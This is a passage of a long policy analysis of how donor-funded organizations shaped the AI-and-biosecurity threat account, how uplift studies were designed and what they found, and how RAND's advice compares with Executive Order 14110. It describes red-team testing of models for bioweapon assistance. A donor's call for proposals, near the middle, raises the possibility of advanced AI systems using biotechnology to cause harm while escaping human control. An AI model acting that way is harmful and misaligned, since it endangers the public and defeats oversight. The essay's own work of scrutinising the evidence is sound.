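| Carter and colleagues for NTI, October 2023 | All four, plus automated science | Over 30 interviews, including with Sandbrink and staff of RAND and Johns Hopkins | Fidelity Charitable; Open Philanthropy supported NTI's programme | Reports disagreement over which tools matter most |
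| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, December 2023 | Chatbots and testing; design tools briefly | NTI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and technical papers | No payer named; Open Philanthropy supported the centre | Would block release of untested models and add liability |
| RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, by early 2026 | Design tools | A comparison of existing tools | Open Philanthropy has funded both | Finds risky tools as openly available as harmless ones |
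| Batalis of CSET, early 2026 | Screening | The record of past attacks | Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money in 2023 | Doubts that knowledge is the main barrier |

The organizations' vocabulary grew more alike even where their opinions did not. NTI's staff wrote of "biodesign tools" in 2023 and 2024, but a working group they later set up uses Sandbrink's phrase, "biological design tools". Johns Hopkins used "AIxBio" in November 2023. NTI was still planning an "AI-Bio Forum" in April 2024 but had renamed it the "AIxBio Global Forum" by July. NTI may only have wanted terms that other people would recognize.

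People who use these words can still disagree about how serious the danger is. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) described the present risks as low but expected them to rise as AI improved. The centre had asked for a ban on releasing untested models 16 months earlier, which makes this assessment surprisingly mild, but the two positions are compatible if the aim is to have rules ready in time.

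The technology also gave people a reason to change their language. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Some of the growth in publications about design tools would probably have happened without donors.

### The Johns Hopkins meeting

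The Johns Hopkins centre held its meeting at the Hotel Washington on 29 November 2023, a month after Biden signed his order, and named all 51 participants. Nineteen worked for the US government, including six at the National Security Council. Four worked for the UK Cabinet Office and joined remotely. Nine came from the AI companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven were the centre's own staff, and four were from RAND, including Nevo and Jeff Alstott.

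Some participants had moved between government and think tanks. Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, attended for the National Security Council. NTI's report lists Greg McKelvey as the White House science office's assistant director for biosecurity, but he came to this meeting from RAND. The participant list included no congressional staff or civil rights groups.

The organizers asked what new legal requirements the country needed beyond the executive order. That wording presupposed that it needed some, although in some later questions on the agenda they asked what further requirements, "if any", were appropriate.

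According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023), the discussion was meant to share perspectives, not to build consensus, and the published recommendations were the centre's alone. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them. The list of participants therefore does not show what they agreed on, or that Meta or the National Security Council wanted a ban on untested models.

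At the end of 2023, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quoted a spokesperson for the centre who said that it had held only "one meeting recently" on AI and biotechnology, almost certainly the November meeting. The spokesperson said that Open Philanthropy had not funded the meeting and that the meeting had not touched on existential risks.

There is no good reason to doubt the statement about funding, but it probably refers to the direct costs of the event. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to the centre may have paid part of the salaries of the seven staff who attended. The centre did not say who paid for the meeting itself.

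The statement about existential risks is accurate only on a fairly strict reading. The summary says the discussion was about preventing "global catastrophic biological risks" from AI, and its authors gave priority to pandemics that might be unstoppable and kill people around the world. Open Philanthropy had been paying the centre to study this category of risk since 2017, though it falls short of human extinction.

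The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security continued to work on the subject after the meeting. It lists a February 2024 submission to the government on carrying out the executive order, a June 2024 paper on which biological abilities evaluators should test for first, and testimony in December 2025.

### NTI's forum

NTI's meetings grew out of its report, in which Carter and colleagues recommended an international forum on AI and biology. NTI released the report in London alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to its *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*. NTI says Carter and Yassif presented the report at a Capitol Hill event nine days later.

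More than 25 people met online on 10 and 11 April 2024 to plan the forum, and they supported the idea. NTI listed representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them, along with experts from China, India and Nigeria. In June, participants at another NTI meeting, in Cambridge, England, worked on a research agenda, starting from a discussion paper that NTI had given them. NTI's staff had considerable influence over both discussions because they had proposed the forum and drafted the paper.

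NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) lists a "shared vision" of the risks and benefits as the forum's first goal. One of the first working groups was to build a common understanding of the threat. NTI therefore openly wanted people to describe the danger in the same way. There are innocent reasons for this. For example, a Chinese laboratory and an American one can hardly compare safety tests if they are testing for different things.

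The same document says that philanthropies or governments might fund the forum, and that its leaders should protect it from undue influence by any one organization or government. NTI hoped to make the forum independent within two or three years. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* names 19 of the forum's more than 25 members but no funder. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to NTI may have paid for some of the organizers, although the grant's stated purposes did not include a forum on AI.

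Four of the 19 had contributed to the 2023 report. Wheeler was an author, and Nevo, James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience and Ryan Ritterson were interviewed for it. A fifth, Claire Qureshi, works at Sentinel Bio, one of the allied donors. The others include people from institutions in Jordan, Singapore, India and China, most of whom probably have little to do with Washington's donors. The forum is considerably more diverse than the group that proposed it, but it started with that group's description of the problem.

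The forum's best-known product is NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, from July 2025. More than 35 experts signed it, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. They asked governments, companies, universities and philanthropies to develop safeguards. NTI (2025) added that the signers' institutions did not necessarily endorse the statement. The forum has since published regular surveys of new AI tools for biology. It has also worked with Concordia AI, a Chinese organization, to set up a group on testing methods, with technical advice from SecureBio.

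In October 2024, NTI and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, also held a meeting for funders of biological research. NTI (2024) lists Open Philanthropy and Sentinel Bio among the participants, alongside much larger funders of science such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. They discussed how to make safety part of their grantmaking, with NTI advising a group that included one of its own donors.

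### Other gatherings

Open Philanthropy paid directly for at least one meeting with congressional staff, an "educational workshop on biosecurity" for which it lists a grant of $198,000 to Stanford University. The short description of the grant does not mention AI, the number of participants or a report. The grant is good evidence that Open Philanthropy paid to teach congressional staff about biosecurity, but weak evidence that it paid to teach them about chatbots.

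The Spirit of Asilomar gathering took place in February 2025, fifty years after the California conference where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. It came too late to be the source of the common account of the threat, since Sandbrink's paper and the NTI and Johns Hopkins reports had already been public for more than a year.

Congressional staff were still attending such discussions in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together experts, staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, and officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Carter was a senior fellow at the Federation when she wrote NTI's report. The participants broadly agreed that advances in AI and biology were changing the risks. But someone who thought the change was small could easily agree with that too, so their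 agreement is little evidence of anyone's views on regulation.

### The donor's own version

When Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team invited proposals on 1 April 2026, it made its own case for linking AI and biological risks. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects* (cwbakerlee, 2026) repeated the concern about people using AI to make weapons and added that advanced AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm.

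This addition goes beyond Sandbrink's paper, which is about what people might do with AI. It connects biosecurity with the concern that machines might escape human control. Ten years earlier, the grantmaker's staff had treated the two as separate subjects.

The team expected to give away more than $100 million in 2026. It was interested in synthesis screening and in software that detects misuse, particularly where AI and biology overlap. It also invited proposals for policy work, advocacy, fellowships, events and media, so organizers of meetings like those at NTI and Johns Hopkins could apply. Critics who think the donors win arguments by repeating them could reasonably cite this list as evidence.

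But much of the call has little to do with AI. Its first category was equipment for slowing the spread of disease, such as protective gear and air filters, which would also be useful in a natural pandemic. The team was also worried about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. It thought even well-meaning scientists might create them.

The call also came too late to explain how the account arose. The staff may have learned from earlier grantees some of what they now ask applicants for.

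### Who persuaded whom

Shared phrases are good evidence that people read each other's work, and people in this field can hardly avoid doing so. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) collected news from 16 organizations concerned with catastrophic biological risks, including Open Philanthropy, Sentinel Bio, NTI, SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Any of these groups could pick up a phrase from another without a meeting or a grant.

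People who meet can influence each other in either direction, so an attendance list doesn't show who persuaded whom. When NTI interviewed McKelvey, a White House official, it may have given him its view of the threat, or he may have told NTI what the White House already thought. Nine people from AI companies heard the case for testing at the Johns Hopkins meeting, but OpenAI had tested GPT-4 before any of these think tanks published a report on the subject, so its employee may have been there to explain testing to the others.

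Hosts also choose whom to invite, and people who disagree with a statement do not sign it. At least 35 people signed the forum's statement, but NTI did not publish how many it asked. If it asked 40, the signatures would be a fair sign of opinion among the experts it knows, but if it asked 200, they would be little evidence of what most of them think.

Drafts of the Johns Hopkins recommendations would be better evidence than any of this. If a draft from before 29 November 2023 already included the ban on untested models and the liability rules, the 51 participants had little to do with those proposals. If the proposals first appeared in a December draft, someone at the meeting may have changed the staff's minds, and the next step would be to find out who.

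## What the funded research found

If donors' money bought conclusions, most of the experiments it helped pay for should have had alarming results. Experiments are a better test than policy reports because they can produce results that their funders and authors didn't want. An uplift study needs a control group with only internet access to show whether the AI helped more than a search engine would have.

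### Two experiments with no control group

In June 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues described a one-hour exercise with students. Two of the researchers worked for SecureBio, which Open Philanthropy supported. The exercise had no control group, but policy papers soon began to cite it.

SecureBio was also responsible for a similar exercise that Anjali Gopal and colleagues published that October. The participants, who had studied biology at college or graduate level, used an open model and found some but not all of the information the authors were looking for. Again, nobody attempted the task with the internet alone. The authors nevertheless argued that future open models would be dangerous, and proposed making developers liable for catastrophes and requiring them to insure against them.

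In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, attacked both exercises in a long post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. 1a3orn began with a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group. The paper argued that some powerful models would be too dangerous to release openly, and 1a3orn followed all its references on biological risk.

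Some of the references were general background on AI in science. Others led to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic, for example, had announced that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its model and that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work, but it had not published the data. 1a3orn thought the remaining two references, the Soice exercise and Sandbrink's paper, were at least trying to be science. Sandbrink's paper contained no experiment and cited the Soice exercise.

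The Center for AI Safety and a think tank called Helena had also cited the exercise, so at least four documents led back to it.

1a3orn then looked up who had funded the authors. By this count, Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, half a million to Helena and $77,000 to Sandbrink, as well as at least $5 million to GovAI and $4 million to the Center for AI Safety. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy may have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and carelessly paid for experiments that could not answer the question. Or it may have wanted something scientific enough to put in a footnote, and got it. 1a3orn acknowledged that the truth might be somewhere in between.

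The citation tracing is more convincing than the suggestion about motives, because anyone can follow the references and check where they end. The funding figures show that Open Philanthropy supported the organizations, but not that it asked for these experiments or saw them before publication. The SecureBio figure is close to the $1.42 million grant for research on the risks of advanced biotechnology, a purpose broad enough to include the exercises without requiring them.

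### How the authors and their allies replied

One author of the October paper, who was not speaking for the whole team, acknowledged that the team had discussed a control group before the experiment and decided against it. The author agreed that, without one, the paper did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk of bioterrorism by people without expertise. But the author still thought future models would, because a chatbot is more like a cheap expert who can answer questions than like a library.

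The same author admitted that the team could have made its argument without the experiment, but thought that running one would make the point clearer to policymakers. This suggests the experiment was partly a demonstration. Demonstrations are not dishonest, but policy papers had been citing the similar June exercise as if it were a measurement.

Other readers objected that GovAI's paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn accepted that the distinction between current and future models deserved more attention, but thought the paper switched between them, describing dangers from models that might be far off and then recommending steps to take soon.

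A SecureBio employee, who disclosed Open Philanthropy funding, said researchers in the field often know things they think would be dangerous to publish. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it. 1a3orn replied that an organization that wants laws passed based on secret evidence has to be above reproach, and should pay people who disagree with it to examine its reasoning.

*AI Biorisk*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, repeats the complaint that GovAI and others cited papers whose claims had no evidence behind them. It points readers to someone else's tracing of the references and does not check them independently.

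### Funded work that pointed the other way

RAND was already running a study with a control group while readers argued over 1a3orn's post. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published the results in January 2024. Their 36 participants, who ranged from novices to experts, planned an imaginary attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two chatbots. One chatbot's users scored slightly above the control group and the other's slightly below, but the differences were not statistically significant, meaning chance could explain them.

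It is unclear whether any of the $30 million in discretionary gifts that Open Philanthropy gave RAND the year before paid for this study. But if a large gift creates pressure to please the donor, RAND should have felt it that winter, and it still published a result that did not support the donor's fears. The result is limited because the study used public versions of the chatbots, which sometimes refused to help. It also came out three months after Biden's executive order, too late to inform it.

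OpenAI published its own larger study the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Participants with AI did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher and students with AI scored 0.25 points higher.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who co-wrote both of the 2023 exercises and had done much to publicize the threat, ran a small controlled test in 2025. He asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar hazard. Those who used AI did slightly worse than those who did not, though the difference was not statistically significant.

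Open Philanthropy also funded at least one paper that directly disputed the threat account. The paper, posted on the philosophy of science repository PhilSci-Archive, argues that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk and that restricting access to AI would do little to reduce that risk. It argues in part that an attacker's hardest problems are practical ones, such as logistics and collecting real-world data, which a chatbot cannot solve. A reader named Smith mentioned the paper in reply to 1a3orn's post and thought it undermined the claim that Open Philanthropy paid only for answers it wanted.

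Smith's point does undermine that claim, but not 1a3orn's observation about which research received attention. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had argued in a paper that developing a weapon is a much greater obstacle than knowing how. 1a3orn could not find a single mention of that paper on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. Open Philanthropy evidently funded people on both sides of the question, but the people who wrote and discussed policy papers paid far more attention to one side, which can happen without a donor arranging it.

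CSET has also been cautious, despite its dependence on Open Philanthropy. Its paper *AI and Biorisk*, by Steph Batalis, explains that even people without expertise can already cause biological harm without AI. Batalis considers basic gaps in biosecurity more urgent than AI, but she does not dismiss the risk from AI and wants safeguards at several points between an idea and an attack. These views would be surprising from a think tank whose job was to frighten Congress about chatbots.

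Researchers with different interests reached a similar view of the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by authors from universities and AI companies, found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or weak in their methods. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the reviewers thought that current models posed no immediate risk, and OpenAI changed its own assessment within about four months. Some of the reviewers worked at Cohere and Mistral AI, which would lose from limits on open models because they release models that anyone can download. Neither this interest nor SecureBio's grants make either group's conclusions wrong.

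### The laboratory trial

These studies all tested what people could write or work out at a desk, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what they could do in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which were harmless stand-ins for the kind of work that worries biosecurity experts.

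Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Refusals might explain RAND's result but cannot explain this one, because the companies' safety classifiers were switched off. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for about 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time.

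Some results also suggested that AI helped. On a cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, a significant difference. The team afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.6.

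Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reported in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AI gave no significant advantage on the most demanding measure. It then described a positive trend. A funder looking for alarming findings could have quoted that trend, but only by omitting the main result.

The trial was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies; Sentinel Bio, one of the allied donors; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. AI companies would presumably like to hear that their products are safe, while a biosecurity donor might more readily believe that they are not, so funding from both was probably better than funding from either alone.

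The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-person advisory board, which commented on the design and approved publication. The funders had no authority over how the team ran the trial. The team registered its main hypothesis before the participants started, and the people who analysed the data did not know who had used AI until they had settled on their methods. With these precautions, the funders had little opportunity to change the result, though they could still have influenced what the trial tested.

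People from the donors' network were involved throughout. Sarah Carter, the lead author of NTI's 2023 report, sat on the advisory board. Jasper Götting of SecureBio and Lennart Justen, a co-author of the October 2023 paper, sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions. Ella Guest, a co-author of the RAND study, helped with design and operations. Many of them had helped to spread the fear being tested. This was the most thorough test of it so far, and they helped to publish the result, which most experts had not expected.

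### A large effect on screen

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a large uplift. Its authors came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They name no funder in their acknowledgements, but SecureBio's grants from Open Philanthropy may have covered some of their time.

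Researchers tested people on eight sets of difficult biology problems, all done on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI.

The reported figure of 4.16 times greater accuracy for people with AI is an odds ratio, which sounds larger than the change in percentages. Accuracy still rose substantially, from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

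On one long task, AI made no difference. The researchers suspect this is because they had given everyone the most important scientific paper at the start. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on that kind of task comes from finding the relevant source.

The paper concluded that AI may be lowering some of the most important barriers to biological weapons, including the need for hands-on knowledge. The study did not test hands-on work, and the paper acknowledged that what happens in a laboratory remained an open question. It also called on governments and developers either to show that models do not make dangerous biology easier or to add much stronger safeguards. In 2023, 1a3orn had complained about this kind of move from an experiment to a policy demand in one paper, though this time the experiment had a control group.

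*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), by a University of Virginia author, compared the two studies and called them the most rigorous attempts yet to base the debate on evidence. That description fits the laboratory trial better than the study by Zhang and colleagues, which did not randomly assign its ten written-task participants. Those ten answered questions on most of the tests.

### Whether the findings follow the money

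AI companies have also run controlled studies. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with 33 participants in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference. But none of their plans was fully workable. The table lists this trial with the other main studies.

| Study | Participants | Control group | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
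| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | Students in three groups | None | Cannot show uplift | Two authors at SecureBio, an Open Philanthropy grantee |
| Gopal and colleagues, October 2023 | People with some biology training | None | Cannot show uplift | SecureBio |
| RAND, January 2024 | 36, from novices to experts | Internet only | No significant difference | RAND, which had $30 million from Open Philanthropy |
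| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet only | Small gains, not significant | OpenAI |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet only | 5.2 per cent with AI, 6.6 per cent without | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices at a computer | Internet only | About 17 per cent accuracy with AI, 5 per cent without | None named; authors at Scale AI and SecureBio |
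| Anthropic, 2026 | 33, with doctorates in biology | Internet only | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without | Anthropic |

Among the five studies with control groups, the three with some link to the donors produced two null results and one large effect. The two that companies ran alone produced one null result and one large effect. Five studies are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results don't suggest that donors' money reliably leads to alarming findings.

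The task and the age of the models explain the pattern better. RAND and OpenAI tested chatbots much weaker than those of 2025. The large effects came in later studies of written or computer work. The laboratory trial found little effect, though its models were about as good as those Zhang and colleagues used. Götting worked on both studies.

The two studies without control groups are the exception. Both came from SecureBio's network and sounded alarming, but neither could have shown that AI made no difference. If Open Philanthropy's money had a bad effect on research, it was probably that it allowed weak experiments like these to be published quickly while federal officials were writing their rules. The same network produced better experiments within months.

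Unpublished results could change this picture. Meta disclosed in 2025 that it had tested how much its Llama 4 model helped novices, but did not give the results. A donor's grantees could also have withheld studies, although the people who ran the laboratory trial published it despite having an obvious reason not to.

### What the null results changed

A researcher who helped to run the laboratory trial wrote in a personal post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, that the trial's results had surprised most of the experts and forecasters consulted. They had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish, against 12 per cent of the control group. He wrote that several people had lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat in response.

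Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a much narrower range after they learned the trial's result and saw one another's forecasts. It is hard to know how much of that change was due to the trial, since people who see each other's forecasts tend to converge anyway. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high.

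Recommendations changed less than opinions did. The METR researcher still wanted companies to develop safeguards before any trial showed an urgent need for them, because good safeguards take months to build. Hong and colleagues asked for repeated testing as models improve. Götting told Transformer, the week after the trial came out, that he favoured many imperfect layers of defence, most of which might have nothing to do with AI. GovAI, which 1a3orn accused of relying on weak evidence, lists *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a stronger and less convenient study, among its research.

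There is a reasonable case for keeping the recommendations. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are already well out of date. If the concern was always about future models, a null result for the tested models should reduce it only a little. Screening DNA orders would also be useful against attackers who don't use chatbots.

Advocates can maintain an argument about future models despite any number of null results. The METR researcher suggested that companies think in advance about which results would make safeguards urgent, but he did not suggest which results would justify relaxing them. If advocates named such a result, they would have a much better answer to 1a3orn's charge that nothing in this research could have convinced them that open models were safe enough.

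Grantees have begun to acknowledge that safeguards have drawbacks. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reported, based on interviews, that safeguards on AI models often get in the way of legitimate biological research. This was an inconvenient finding for NTI to publish, since it had been among the organizations asking for controls on such models.

### Who chose the questions

The donors' influence is easier to see in which studies were done and when. NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre made their main recommendations in 2023, but the first large laboratory trial didn't begin until the summer of 2025. The METR researcher thought it should have happened sooner. The trial cost $1.9 million, about a seventh of what Open Philanthropy gave RAND for biosecurity in May 2023, so Open Philanthropy could have afforded one at the start.

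He blamed a shortage of capable people more than a shortage of money, since the trial took four people more than a year to set up. That explanation is probably right but incomplete. Open Philanthropy had been paying to train people in biosecurity since about 2018, and many of them went into policy. A donor that wanted an early answer about laboratory work could have tried to train more people to run trials.

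SecureBio built its test of practical knowledge about viruses at a cost that the METR researcher put at about $400,000. The test is quick to repeat on each new model, and the models soon outscored the experts. People who read those scores expected novices to do much better in the laboratory than the trial found. The cheaper test produced striking scores before the slower trial had results, which was enough to raise expectations without anyone distorting the findings.

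All the studies also examine whether AI would help someone do harm. None compares that danger with the biosecurity gaps that Batalis thinks are more urgent, or with what the same models might contribute to medicine. A health ministry with the same budget might well have studied those questions first.

After the null result, discussion moved to people with more experience. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested recruiting researchers two to five years past their doctorates. This is a sensible next step, because most biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled attackers than about beginners. However, the threat became famous in 2023 because of a different claim, about untrained people.

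Trials with experts would be harder to run and would need funding. The METR researcher proposed that AI companies pool money for them or that government AI safety institutes run them. The companies would have their own interests at stake, but a government institute could choose its own research questions.

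## From recommendations to the 2023 executive order

On 19 September 2023, four months before RAND published its null result on chatbots and attack planning, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics" (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott 2023). This may be compatible with RAND's later result, because a chatbot can assist an attacker without being more useful than a search engine. But a senator would probably have taken Alstott to mean that chatbots helped more than a search engine would, and he cited no experiment showing this. The only earlier work in his footnotes was testimony by his boss, Jason Matheny.

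Alstott ended with six recommendations. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI 41 days later, and Senator Ted Cruz has claimed that it "captures all six". Comparing the two texts shows fairly directly how much of the advice from someone at a funded institution became policy.

### From licensing to six recommendations

Alstott had been taking proposals to Congress since the spring. The plan he circulated in April, which he said was not a RAND report, would have required licences for advanced AI. His third recommendation in September was similar to licensing, though he did not call it that. It called for independent assessments of the most powerful models before and during training and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Under his proposal, the government could hold back a model that failed. Matheny explicitly recommended licensing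 to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

RAND says it has a demanding review process for its research publications. Alstott's testimony carried a note that it was not a research publication, and he added that the opinions were his own. Witnesses normally speak for themselves, but this means RAND's research review offers little reassurance about his advice. RAND's conflict-of-interest rules presumably still covered him as an employee.

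The senators were receptive. Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that it reinforced a fear he already had. *Advanced Technology* (2023), the U.S. Senate's official record of the hearing, lists two other witnesses, Gregory Allen and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick. At least two of the three witnesses therefore worked for organizations with large Open Philanthropy grants. This fits the complaint that lawmakers hear one donor's concerns from several experts, although the subcommittee chose the witnesses.

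### Comparing the two texts

Alstott and Biden's staff both defined the most powerful models by the number of operations used to train them. Alstott suggested a threshold of 10²⁶, which he said was several times more than any existing system had needed. The same number appears in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The table compares his recommendations with Section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security. The last two rows of the table show provisions he had not recommended.

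| Alstott's recommendation | What Biden ordered | Match | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners report clusters; cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Partial | A 2021 executive order covered foreign cloud customers |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Developers above the same threshold report how they protect their models | Partial | White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 |
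| Independent assessors test these models, and the government can hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of safety tests | Weak | OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, early 2023 |
| Companies and government share safety problems under a legal "safe harbour" | Nothing equivalent in Section 4 | None | – |
| Suppliers of made-to-order DNA and of DNA-making machines check their customers | A screening framework covers customers; federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it | Partial | Industry protocol, 2017; government guidance |
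| Suppliers screen DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers dangerous sequences but sets no length | Partial | Industry protocol, 2017; government guidance |
| – | Developers report models trained mainly on biological data above 10²³ operations | Only in the order | Sandbrink had described the concern, June 2023 |
| – | The National Academies study AI and biosecurity | Only in the order | – |

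Biden's order covered the subjects of five of the six recommendations but adopted none of them in full. Cruz's claim is therefore wrong if "captures" means that Biden ordered what Alstott had asked for, but closer to the truth if it means only that the order and the recommendations covered mostly the same subjects.

The order was usually weaker than the recommendation. Alstott had wanted cloud companies to check any customer who might be training a powerful model, but Biden's rule applied only to foreign customers. Alstott had also suggested that clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips should count as large. The order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have reached that threshold only if each chip could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, more than Nvidia's best chips could do in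 2023. The order therefore probably covered fewer clusters than Alstott wanted.

The difference was greatest on testing. Companies had to tell the government how their models performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. Until official guidance was ready, these reports had to include any tests of whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons. But a company that had done no such tests would have nothing to report, and Section 4 gave no official the power to delay a release.

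The screening rules also left a gap. Biden could make safe purchasing a condition of federal research grants, but a private buyer could still order DNA from a supplier that did no screening. Alstott had wanted screening to be a legal requirement.

Biden's staff might have agreed with Alstott on every point and still written a similar order, because a president can act only under powers that the Constitution or Congress has given him. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the reports from developers, and on emergency powers for the rules about foreign cloud customers. Licences for AI developers and a legal safe harbour would probably have needed a new law.

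### The biological provisions

Alstott's list does not include the parts of the order that most clearly reflect the AI-bio threat account. The order sets a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of the general threshold. The lower threshold makes sense only if small, specialized models can be dangerous. Sandbrink had described this concern about biological design tools in June. The lower threshold is also likely to reach smaller developers, so the critics' worry about competition applies more strongly to it than to the general threshold, which no existing model had passed.

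The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend how the government might regulate such models. The Defense Department had to commission the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI could increase biological risks. Both studies were also to cover how AI could reduce the dangers. Biden's staff evidently took the threat seriously but ordered more research before deciding on most restrictions.

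Whoever suggested the 10²³ threshold influenced the order's treatment of biology more than Alstott's testimony did. It could have been an official, a scientist, a company or RAND itself, whose private advice may have gone further than Alstott's public testimony.

Biden's executive order addressed biological weapons, and its eight principles for AI policy also covered civil rights, privacy, workers and consumer protection. Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about the risks and benefits of open models, but did not restrict them. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had feared that biological weapons would crowd out other concerns in Congress. The order is only modest evidence against that argument, because an executive order can cover many subjects at once more easily than a congressional committee can.

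### Ideas that were already in circulation

Several of the matching provisions had a history independent of Alstott. The rules on foreign cloud customers built on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. In his order, Biden also directed the White House science office to draw on existing government guidance in writing its DNA-screening framework.

Protecting models from theft was also an established aim. Sella Nevo of RAND, who studied the subject, told VentureBeat that the order's provisions on model theft were already among the commitments leading AI companies had made to the White House. Biden's order made part of that voluntary promise a reporting requirement, which was a real change but a smaller one than creating a new policy.

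The strongest textual match is the figure of 10²⁶ operations, because two people who chose a threshold separately might well have picked different numbers. But a round number somewhat above the computation used to train the largest existing models was a natural choice. Alstott could also have got the figure from the White House, where he had worked until 2022, and he may have known in September what his former colleagues were considering.

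### RAND's part in the drafting

Cruz set out evidence beyond the similarity of the texts in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, which is on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. He relied mainly on a December 2023 Politico article. According to the letter, Matheny openly acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4.

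These accounts can all be true, because an initial recommendation can be many pages long and written as a legal provision. It is much less clear how much of RAND's wording remained in the executive order. A White House lawyer might have copied a paragraph unchanged, or used it as one of several versions and rewritten it completely.

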